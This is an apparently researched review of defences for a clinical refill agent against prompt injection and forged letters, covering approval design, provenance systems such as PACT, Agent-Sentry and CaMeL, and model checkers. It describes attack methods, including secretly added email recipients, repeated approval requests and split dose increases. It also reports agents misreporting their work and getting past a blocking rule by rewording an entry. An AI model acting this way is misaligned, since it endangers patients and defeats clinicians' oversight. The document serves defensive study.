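1. The validator stores the proposed order and computes a fingerprint of its arguments. The agent receives only a reference number.
2. Ordinary code writes a summary from the stored order and shows it to the prescriber.
3. The prescriber's approval is saved with the fingerprint, a single-use number and an expiry time.
4. The validator repeats the workflow checks and runs the stored order once.

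If the agent sends different arguments with the same reference number, the validator refuses them. Many developers would have to add this protection themselves. Kodathala and colleagues examined approval features in common agent software, and in four of the eight they could test for this, the call could still change after a person had approved it. Moving the approval to a separate phone had no measurable benefit over using a trusted screen on the same computer.

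The agent should not write the summary in step 2. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent secretly copies in another address. All 15 models approved the email when the agent's description left out the extra recipient, but all 15 refused it when code listed the actual arguments. Across all tests, summaries written by code raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. No people took part, so the results do not show how often a busy clinician would notice the extra recipient.

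An agent's description can also be wrong without an attack. In all three runs of Gerlach and Fischer's tests, one model wrote that no alarms were active but set the alarm field to "true". A clinician reading the sentence and a program reading the field would have acted on opposite information.

For altered call B, the order for 1,000 mg based on a false statement in a letter, code could compare the order with the active prescription and show this:

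```
RENEW PRESCRIPTION, PATIENT 1001
  drug:         metformin tablet
  dose:         1,000 mg       CHANGED, was 500 mg
  frequency:    twice daily
  daily total:  2,000 mg       CHANGED, was 1,000 mg
  pharmacy:     PH-17
```

Kodathala and colleagues put the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. A hospital might do better to leave the explanation out. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, explanations of an AI's advice do not reliably make people more critical of it and sometimes increase their trust in wrong advice.

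### How well clinicians catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A good refill agent would make mistakes less often than the AI in this experiment, but clinicians might then be even less prepared for a mistake when it happened.

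One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign of this problem. It compared physicians who had a chatbot's help with physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart, and their diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the AI, but the trial did not measure how often they would catch a wrong suggestion.

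Studies of AI-written drafts suggest that whether clinicians catch an error depends on its type. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, summarises a trial in a children's emergency department where clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Reviewers judged none of the errors left in the physicians' records likely to have serious consequences. Still, a dose of 1,000 mg reads like ordinary clinical text, just as a wrongly expanded abbreviation does, so an approver might miss it too.

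Human review is still worthwhile. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to catch because the reader had to notice that something was missing. An approval screen can help by stating the gap, for example "no kidney test in the past year".

AI-drafted replies to portal messages are probably the closest widely used equivalent to an agent's draft orders. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In the live trials that reported a rate, clinicians used 12% to 36% of drafts. In one of these trials, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Their caution seems justified, since about 7% of drafts in a simulation with cancer patients' questions posed a risk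 of severe harm or death. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians had to edit nearly all drafts in live trials.

But checking takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers a study of 146,000 portal conversations, reports that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than they would need to write the reply themselves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that clinicians at Columbia University's medical center replied 29.5% faster when they used a draft, but average response times rose by 8.6% after the center adopted the tool. The researchers attributed the increase partly to the work of reviewing drafts.

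None of these studies measured how well clinicians review orders drafted by an agent. Clinicians may check orders less carefully than letters, because they are used to rewriting letters, while an order has only a few fields and a button to sign it. Even for longer documents, the amount of editing varies widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written visit notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. An unedited note may have needed no changes, or the physician may not have read it closely, and the edit count doesn't show which. Yesil therefore recommends comparing the AI's original drafts with the final records to find errors that reviewers missed.

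### Which actions should need approval

If a refill takes ten tool calls and every call needs approval, a nurse who handles 40 refills a day will get 400 approval requests a day, most of them for harmless searches. The nurse would quickly develop the alert fatigue that prescribing software already causes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, found that most of the 15 with an approval step require approval for individual commands or calls.

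An attacker can exploit this by making the agent send request after request until someone approves one. Kodathala and colleagues were able to check seven agent programs for a limit on the number of requests in a run, and none had one. Their own design has limits, but the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

A hospital could keep approvals for the actions most likely to cause harm:

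| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Search the open chart | None, because code checks the request and the results |
| Create a draft order | None, because the draft has no effect until someone signs it |
| Renew a prescription with no changes | A prescriber, who could sign several together |
| Change a drug, dose or frequency | A prescriber, one order at a time, with the change highlighted |
| Cancel an active order | A prescriber, one at a time |
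| Send a message to a patient | A member of the care team, who reads it first |

Nearly all of the 40 patients in an interview study wanted a clinician to review AI-drafted messages, according to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*. The researchers recommended that the record system block any unreviewed message.

Code should determine which row an action belongs to by comparing the action's arguments with the record. Some agent software can instead rely on the agent to ask for help when its confidence is low, but this is a poor safeguard against injection because the model may remain fully confident after reading a convincing false letter.

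Under these rules, a prescriber would see call B as a single order with the doubled dose highlighted. The prescriber would be much more likely to notice the change than if the order appeared among 400 other requests, but might still believe the letter and sign.

Requiring human approval for fewer actions means the others go ahead without close review, so an attacker will try to make a harmful action look routine. If a hospital let small dose changes through as routine, for example, an attacker could split a large increase across several refills. The validator can prevent this by comparing each new dose with the last one a prescriber approved individually, rather than with the most recent refill.

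## Tracing where each argument came from

If a hospital lets patients use any licensed pharmacy, PH-42 in altered call A would pass every check described so far, because it is a real pharmacy. The order should go there if the patient asked for PH-42 in the portal message, but not if the number came only from the attacker's letter. The pharmacy field is the same in both cases, so the validator also needs the value's provenance, a record of which source it came from.

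### Labels and roles

Provenance tracking has three steps:

1. Label each source when its text or data enters the run. The nurse's request, the active prescription, the portal message and the letter each get their own label.
2. Carry the labels along. When the software or the model combines values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lowest trust level among them. A summary of the chart and the letter is therefore no more trusted than the letter.
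3. Before a call runs, compare the labels on each argument with what the argument's role requires.

In symbols, for a result made from values x and y, and for a proposed call c:

```
sources(result) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)
trust(result)   = min(trust(x), trust(y))

P(c)  ⇔  for every argument a in c:
            trust(a) ≥ the minimum for a's role
         ∧  no source of a is forbidden for that role
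         ∧  every condition attached to a has been met
```

P must also be true before a call runs. The rule simplifies one from *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system called PACT. PACT ranks trusted software highest, followed by the user, internal tool results and outside content.

A single ranking does not quite fit a clinic, because a patient may choose the pharmacy but not the dose. A hospital would also have to list the acceptable sources for each argument:

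| Argument | Sources that may set it in a refill |
|---|---|
| Patient | The session |
| Drug, dose and frequency | The active prescription |
| Pharmacy | The pharmacy on file, or the patient's own message |
| Text of a reply to the patient | Any source, because a member of staff reads it before it goes out |

Under these rules, the pharmacy in call A fails, and so does the dose in call B, which came from the letter. For a refill, comparing the dose with the active prescription is a simpler way to get the same result. Tracing provenance is more useful when the hospital has no earlier record to compare with, as with a new pharmacy or drug.

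### PACT

Fan and colleagues argue that a defence should judge each argument of a tool call separately, not the call as a whole. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A rule for the whole call must either block the email because its body came from the page, or allow it and let the page choose the recipient too.

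PACT gives each argument one of six roles. Targets (such as recipients and web addresses), commands and credentials confer authority, so PACT doesn't let outside text fill them. Content, such as the body of a message, can come from anywhere. The rules for control settings and for selectors, which pick out an object, depend on the tool.

A dose doesn't fit neatly into these roles. It looks like ordinary content, but it determines how much of a drug the patient takes. Choosing the wrong role can let attacks through or stop legitimate tasks. The share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 40% when the researchers deliberately labelled every target as content, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by the same amount when they labelled all content as targets.

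PACT made the right decision in all 17 main test scenarios when it was given correct labels in advance. The researchers then ran it on the AgentDojo benchmark, where it had to work out the roles and sources itself. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that the three strongest of their five models completed.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
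| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

Both defences blocked every attack on these models. But the benchmark has only 27 attack tasks, and the models resisted 89% to 96% of them without a defence, so PACT stopped only one to three attacks per model. The evidence that PACT protects well is therefore weaker than the evidence that it interferes less with legitimate work than CaMeL does.

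### Working out the source of a value

A language model does not attach a source to each value it writes. If it writes "1,000 mg" after reading the chart and the letter, the number could have come from either, or from its training. The cautious approach is to give everything the model writes the lowest trust level of anything it has read. But once the model has read the letter, this would block the correct dose too.

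PACT first looks for an exact match between the argument and an earlier input. If it finds none, it applies fixed rules for common transformations and then uses a language model, defaulting to low trust when the result is uncertain. On 20 real tools, it identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and its source 77.4% of the time. The most serious remaining error was giving a tool's output too much trust. A hospital could make this mistake by trusting everything from its record system, which also holds scanned letters.

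The labels also have to carry over from one step to the next. In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues turned off tracking across steps, and the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%. Outside text that had passed through another tool now looked like an internal result. Clinical records have the same problem when a doctor copies a patient's claim into a signed note.

Text can also influence an agent without supplying any value, as when the letter's false report of a kidney test leads the agent to skip its own search. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that looks for this kind of influence as well as copied text. On the researchers' own set of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of real connections it finds with the share of its findings that are correct. FIDES, an earlier label-tracking system, scored 0.52. NeuroTaint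 examines a run after it finishes, so it could help a hospital investigate a wrong order but not prevent one.

All of these methods depend on the first label being right. Most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. If a nurse pasted the letter's text into a request, such a system would trust the false dose as much as the nurse's own words.

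### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) learns from an agent's past legitimate runs where each argument normally comes from. In most past refills, for example, the dose would have come from the active prescription. A 1,000 mg dose from an uploaded letter would therefore stand out, even if that were a common dose.

Agent-Sentry checks each action in up to three stages. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments with past runs, then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. If the action is ambiguous, Agent-Sentry checks whether sensitive values, such as recipients, have appeared in legitimate runs and come from trusted sources this time. If the action is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request.

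The researchers tested two versions of the classifier on runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the benchmark of less predictable tasks. They also ran CaMeL and Progent, which enforces written rules for each tool.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, rule-based | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 |
| Agent-Sentry, machine-learned | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.3 |
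| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 |
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 |

The Agent-Sentry figures are for runs that the researchers held back when fitting the classifier. The paper's headline figures, 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed, come from rules fitted and tested on the same runs.

The learned version needs many examples. It did much better on a set of 5,380 runs that the researchers generated, blocking 96.8% of attacks and allowing 96.4% of legitimate runs. But when they trained it only on that set and tested it on the original benchmark tasks, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. A hospital that trained such a system on simulated refills could therefore find that it blocked many real refills.

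Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to identify the source of each argument. The software checks some of these attributions, for instance by looking for the value in the named source. If a manipulated model attributed 1,000 mg to the prescription, this check would find only 500 mg there. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that such checks reduce but do not remove the dependence on the model.

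They also acknowledge that the final stage cannot reliably stop a fake invoice that looks real but contains the attacker's account number. That stage checks for commands and claims of authority in places where a document would normally describe something. The false letter behind call B is the medical equivalent of that invoice, because a specialist's letter would ordinarily include a sentence reporting a new dose.

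*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate system with almost the same name, has a similar limit. It reruns a step after removing instructions from the outside text, to see whether the agent still proposes the same action. No attack succeeded in its AgentDojo tests, and the agents completed 76.1% of tasks while under attack. But the cleaning step is designed to keep evidence relevant to the task, so it would probably leave the false dose in place.

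### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses ordinary code to move values, which avoids much of the guesswork about their sources. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *CaMeLoT*. One model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside text and extracts the values the program asks for. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Policy code checks these labels before each tool call.

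For the metformin refill, the program might be:

```
message = read_message(open_message)
drug    = extract(message, "drug requested")
rx      = find_active_prescription(open_patient, drug)

create_medication_request(
  patient    = open_patient,
  medication = rx.drug,
  dose       = rx.dose,
  frequency  = rx.frequency,
  pharmacy   = pharmacy_on_file(open_patient),
  status     = "draft")
```

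The second model performs the `extract` step. Hostile text in the message could make the model return the name of another drug the patient takes, but could not change the dose. The interpreter can trace the dose to the prescription because it copied the value itself.

The original version of this protection used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. The protection also prevents a lot of legitimate work. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success on newly written test cases from 17.5% to 2.5%, but agents completed only 27.5% of their tasks. The PromptArmor filter let 7.5% of attacks through, but agents completed 90% of their tasks.

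CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models, though not consistently. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on industrial maintenance tasks shared by several agents. Completion fell from 87.5% to 82.1% with GPT-5.5, from 88.4% to 67.0% with Claude Fable 5, and from 81.2% to 64.3% with the older GPT-4.1. Most failures happened because the data required a step that the fixed program did not include.

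The same researchers found a weakness when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. The first agent can put text from a database into its request, and the second then treats that text as a trusted instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends such data separately from the request. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Without a defence, two older models accounted for most of the failures, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies on labels, so these results measure how well CaMeL prevents extra steps, not how well it catches a wrong argument.

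CaMeL's labels can miss some kinds of influence. Suppose the program sets the dose to 1,000 mg if the letter reports an increase and to 500 mg otherwise. Both numbers are part of the trusted program, but the letter determines which one the agent uses. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the interpreter can fail to record this type of dependence.

Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole program before any tool runs. Adapted to a refill, one of its rules could read:

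```
AG(create_order ⇒ dose_trusted)
```

AG means "at every step of every possible run". A rule can also require one call to come before another, so CaMeLoT could reject a refill program that never looks up the patient's kidney function. The model that wrote the program then receives a description of the problem and can try to fix it.

### Medication reconciliation

In medication reconciliation, staff compare a patient's medication list with the new instructions after a hospital stay or specialist visit, and correct the list. A discharge letter is meant to change doses, stop some drugs and start others, so the values the agent needs come from an outside document. The agent cannot do this job if the hospital lets only its own signed prescriptions set a dose, but letting letters set doses would also allow call B.

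None of the three systems solves this problem. With PACT, the hospital still has to choose between treating a dose as content, which lets call B through, and treating it as conferring authority, which blocks reconciliation. Agent-Sentry would learn from past reconciliations that doses often come from letters, so call B would look normal. A CaMeL program could go through the drugs in a letter one by one, but it could not add an unplanned step, such as a blood test the letter requires before one of them is restarted. The hospital would also face the same choice as with PACT when writing CaMeL's policy on labels.

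The researchers also didn't build any of the three systems for clinical records. Fan and colleagues tested PACT on 25 hand-labelled scenarios from five fields, including healthcare, and it made no errors. Agent-Sentry's seven test settings include banking, travel and shopping but nothing clinical, and AgentDojo, the main benchmark for CaMeL, has no clinical tasks. None of these tests shows how the systems would perform on medication reconciliation.

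The closest measurement comes from *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), which planted false statements in an agent's memory and then ranked the memory's contents partly by how much the system trusted the channel they came through. When most of the untrusted material was harmless, a strong preference for trusted channels raised the share of correct answers from 32% to 70%. When the evidence needed for the right answers had come through untrusted channels, the system retrieved none of that evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Reconciliation resembles the second case because the outside letter contains the information the agent needs.

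### Honest and false text with the same label

Even a perfect record of sources would not distinguish a genuine letter from a false one if both arrived by the same route. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number. The payment is legitimate even though the agent has to read the number from a tool. But if an attacker planted a number in the same place, it would have the same source. Similarly, if someone adds a false sentence to a genuine discharge letter, that sentence and the real instructions have the same source label.

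More detailed labels help if they record something the hospital has verified. A letterhead does not count. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) explains that a statement about where a text came from is part of the text, so an attacker can forge it. The evidence has to come from outside the text, for example from a digital signature or the identity of the sending system. A hospital could then trust a letter that another hospital had signed and sent electronically more than the same letter uploaded by a patient. This would expose many forgeries, but it would not catch a wrong dose that the other hospital had written in a signed letter.

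Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish between what influenced an action and what supports it. Provenance can show that the letter influenced the dose, but determining whether the letter justifies the dose may require evidence from other sources.

### What to do with a dose from a letter

A hospital can treat a dose change in a letter as a proposal. The simplest way is for the agent to enter the new dose as a draft, leaving the active medication list unchanged until a prescriber decides. The approval screen for call B, which already highlights the change from 500 mg to 1,000 mg, could add "source: letter uploaded by patient, sender not verified". The record system has to keep that label with the dose and prevent other programs from reading the draft as a current prescription. This option is quick to build, but it still depends on a busy prescriber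 questioning the letter.

A safer option is to confirm the dose with the clinic named in the letter. Staff should take the clinic's phone number from the hospital's directory, because a forged letter could include the forger's number. Calling the clinic would expose a forged or altered letter, and might reveal that the clinic had copied another patient's dose by mistake. The call takes staff time at the hospital and the clinic, and the clinic may be closed when the patient needs the drug.

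PACT could record such a confirmation as a certificate. It lets a trusted procedure certify a value for a particular role, and the value then passes a check it would otherwise have failed. The letter stays in the list of sources, and the certificate applies only to that role.

The hospital could also require a second source, such as a pharmacy record showing that the patient has already received the higher dose. The two sources must be independent, so a progress note that repeats the letter doesn't count, and neither does a message from the patient who uploaded it. Karunanidhi cites Louck's argument that an attacker can make false information look trustworthy by passing it through an agent's summary or by manufacturing agreement between sources. Software can check a pharmacy record in seconds, but there may be no record yet of a dose that a specialist raised yesterday.

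These options can be combined. Every dose from an outside letter could start as a draft, and the prescriber could approve it without a phone call if the pharmacy record matched. For drugs such as warfarin and opioids, where a wrong dose can quickly cause serious harm, the hospital could always require confirmation from the clinic. In call B, the pharmacy record would still show 500 mg, so the prescriber would have a reason to phone the specialist before signing.

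## False clinical statements that pass every rule

Altered call B, the order for 1,000 mg of metformin, has the right patient, a valid drug code, a permitted dose and draft status. Only the reason is false, because no specialist raised the dose. Code cannot detect this error from the letter alone.

A hospital might therefore add a model checker, a second language model that judges whether the record supports the proposed call. Two studies from November 2026 measured how much such a checker adds to ordinary rules. One gave agents misleading documents, and the other planted errors in records of an agent's actions.

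### A radiology simulation with misleading documents

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents do paperwork in a simulated radiology department. The agents had to record whether anyone had communicated an urgent finding, draft the radiology notes for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), and update the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

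The study used 48 invented cases, which three radiologists revised until they agreed on the right answers. Forty-three of the cases also had a second version, in which one document from outside the department contained a misleading statement. Each agent handled all 91 versions under each of three levels of safeguard, for 1,638 runs in total.

The misleading statements resembled ordinary clinical mistakes. In one case, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the left when the department's own report said it was on the right. In another, a GP's letter passed on a patient's claim that an MRI done elsewhere had been normal, though no report was available. Clinicians who reviewed the design thought hidden commands in outside reports were implausible, so none of the statements gave the agent an instruction. The results therefore don't measure resistance to injected commands, but they are the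 closest available test of a case like the false metformin letter.

Each level of safeguard included the one before it:

1. Permissions only. The software checked the agent's access, the format of each entry, and whether everything in it concerned the same patient.
2. Rules. Eleven deterministic rules checked, for example, that each cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination, and that the record contained an entry for any phone call the agent claimed had happened. The software rejected any claim about status that had no rule to check it.
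3. Rules and a model checker. Gemma-4-31B, an open model running on the hospital's own server, read every entry that passed the rules. It could see all the documents available to the agent, and it judged whether they supported the entry.

When a safeguard blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice. Ordinary code then compared what the agent recorded with the radiologists' answers. The main measure was the share of runs with a high-severity error, one that could immediately affect a patient's care, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body.

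| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error (95% interval) | Accurate documents | One misleading document | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7% to 26.2%) | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Rules | 16.7% (11.0% to 22.3%) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Rules and model checker | 13.2% (8.0% to 18.4%) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

The intervals are wide because some cases were much harder than others, so comparing the safeguards on the same cases shows their effects more clearly. The rules lowered the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so they may have had no effect. The model checker lowered it by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). Together they lowered it by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5), or about a third of the errors.

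These averages across agents were exploratory, and the effect was too small to confirm for any single agent. The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Another Claude model had helped draft the cases, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

The safeguards did little to reduce the extra errors caused by misleading documents. With permissions only, agents made high-severity errors about 10 percentage points more often when a document was misleading, compared with about 9 points more often with every safeguard on. Most of the improvement came from preventing errors that agents would have made even without a misleading document.

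### Agents that read the false statement and believed it

An agent could make these errors by overlooking a document or by trusting it too much. Eminovic and colleagues found that agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, and that this share was the same whether or not the run ended in a high-severity error. In these runs, 58% of the agents' seriously wrong statements cited the misleading document as their source, including all 14 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. MiniMax M3 often made errors without opening the document.

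The case of the MRI done elsewhere shows how hard such a claim is to stop. The agent should have left the follow-up open and asked for clarification, but four of the six agents made a high-severity error, and three still did with every safeguard on. In another case, an outside report called a growth on the adrenal gland probably benign, while the department's own report recommended further tests. No agent adopted the benign label. This case may have been easier because the department's report contradicted the false claim, whereas nothing in the record contradicted the patient's account of the MRI. The false metformin letter is more like the MRI case, since the record would show an old prescription for 500 mg even if a specialist had recently raised the dose.

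The safeguards also blocked many correct entries. With rules alone, 125 of 196 blocks (64%) were unnecessary, and half of those came from the rule that rejected any status claim that had no dedicated check. With the model checker added, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were unnecessary. The agents still completed as many tasks because they could revise and resubmit. In a hospital, each unnecessary block would require another attempt or some of a clinician's time.

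In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a high-severity error still got through. One agent tried to record that a patient definitely had no pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, and described this as a final report. Its source was an outside scan from two days earlier. A rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent then deleted the claim about the report's status but kept the claim that there was no clot, and the second version went through.

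During development, the same model checker had done much better against injected commands, stopping 24 of 25 scripted attacks in which an agent followed instructions hidden in a document. The researchers had refined the checker's prompt on those cases, so the figure is probably too high. The difference still makes sense, because a false clinical statement gives the resulting entry a supporting document in the record, which an entry made on an injected command usually lacks.

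Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging any statement that conflicts with another source, making the agent state its uncertainty when sources disagree, and requiring a person's confirmation before closing a task. The last recommendation follows from the finding that 55% of the high-severity errors arose when the agent reported that it had finished.

### False details in clinical notes

Models also accept false medical statements outside agent tasks. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Researchers added one invented recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance. The researchers also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by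 physicians, in wording that ranged from neutral to emotional or leading. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, whereas HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* says 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's account includes no error rates, so it supports the general finding but not an estimate of how often a model would accept a false line in a letter.

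An earlier study by members of the same group does give rates. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put one fabricated detail into each clinical prompt and counted how often a model elaborated on it as if it were real. The rate ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the models, from 53% to 23%. These models are now old, but misleading documents also raised the error rate of the much newer Charité agents, even though those agents had instructions to preserve the certainty of their sources and record only what the documents supported.

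### Measuring a checker with paired errors

A hospital could test a checker by planting errors in an agent's work, but counting only the errors the checker catches can be badly misleading. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested language models as judges of simulated customer-service runs. One small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also flagged all 100 correct ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish between them.

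Ghafouri avoided this problem by pairing each faulty run with the correct run it came from. The study started with 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench and produced 416 copies with one error each. A judge read the original and the copy separately and decided whether each was safe. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the difference between how often the judge flags the faulty copies and how often it flags their originals:

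```
Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n
  = P(flag | faulty copy) − P(flag | correct original)
```

n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the original. Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs. It flags only the faulty copy in 70, only the original in 5, both in 20 and neither in 5. It has caught 90% of the errors, but Δ is (70 − 5) / 100, or 0.65, because in 20 pairs it would have raised the alarm anyway. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses or flags everything scores 0.

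Ghafouri used six open models as judges, including MedGemma, which Google had trained further on medical material, and varied how much of each run they could see. When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Showing them the tool calls helped a lot, and adding the data returned from the health record helped about as much again. When they saw the full run, paired discrimination averaged 0.75.

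The judges got worse at detecting misreported values, such as a wrong potassium level, when they could also read the agent's reasoning. Their paired discrimination for these errors fell by 0.18. A hospital's model checker should therefore see the tool calls and what the record returned, but probably not the agent's explanation of them.

### Rules and model judges compared

Ghafouri also ran the same faulty copies through a rule-based checker with access to the full health record. The table compares the checker's results with a majority vote of the six judges, who saw the full run.

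| Planted error | Copies | Caught by rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts a test result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
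| Valid but wrong code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The rules and the judges tend to miss different kinds of errors, so together they caught 97% of them. For every type except misreported values, either the rules or the judges caught every error. The dozen or so errors that both missed must therefore have been misreported values, about a fifth of that type.

The rules worked well where someone had written an exact test, such as whether the agent had looked up a result before placing an order. They missed the wrong codes because none of them tested what a code meant. The judges could detect a code for a different test than the one requested, but they were unreliable at comparing numbers. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had rated a misreported value as safe, and in nine of them the judge had written in its explanation that the value contradicted the record. Ordinary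 code can compare two numbers, so a hospital could probably catch many of these errors by having a program check every result the agent quotes against the record.

Adding more judges helped little because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together scored about 0.85, while the best single judge scored 0.81. Medical training did not help. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and the other five judges caught all of them.

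The way the original runs were selected helped the rules reach their 71% result. Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it passed the rule checker, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on any of the originals. In a real clinic, they would sometimes block legitimate orders. The tasks were also short, with one error at a time, and 32 of the 34 original runs with medication orders came from a script rather than an agent.

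For call B, the Charité result, in which 17.4% of runs with a misleading document still ended in a high-severity error, is a better guide than the 97%. The 97% is unreliable here because each planted error conflicted with the task or with something in the record, such as a test result or the patient's identity, and a careful reader could notice the conflict. In call B, the letter explains the only discrepancy, and the order follows from the letter.

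### How many warnings would be real

Even if a judge rarely flags correct runs, most of its warnings can be false when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real. The calculation uses the share of runs with an error (p), the share of errors the judge catches (s) and the share of correct runs it flags by mistake (f).

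```
share of warnings that are real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))
```

That judge was Gemma 3 27B, which tied with one other for the highest paired discrimination. It caught 85% of the errors and flagged about 2.6% of the correct runs. If an agent handled 10,000 refills and 100 contained an error, the judge would catch 85 errors and miss 15. It would also flag 2.6% of the 9,900 correct refills, or about 257. Of those 342 warnings, 85, or 25%, would be real. Another judge, gpt-oss 20B, raised fewer false alarms, so a larger share of its warnings would be real, but it caught only 71% of the errors.

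For Gemma 3 27B, the share of real warnings depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Refills with an error | Real warnings | False warnings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (500 in 10,000) | 425 | 247 | 63% |
| 1% (100 in 10,000) | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| 0.1% (10 in 10,000) | 8 or 9 | 260 | 3% |

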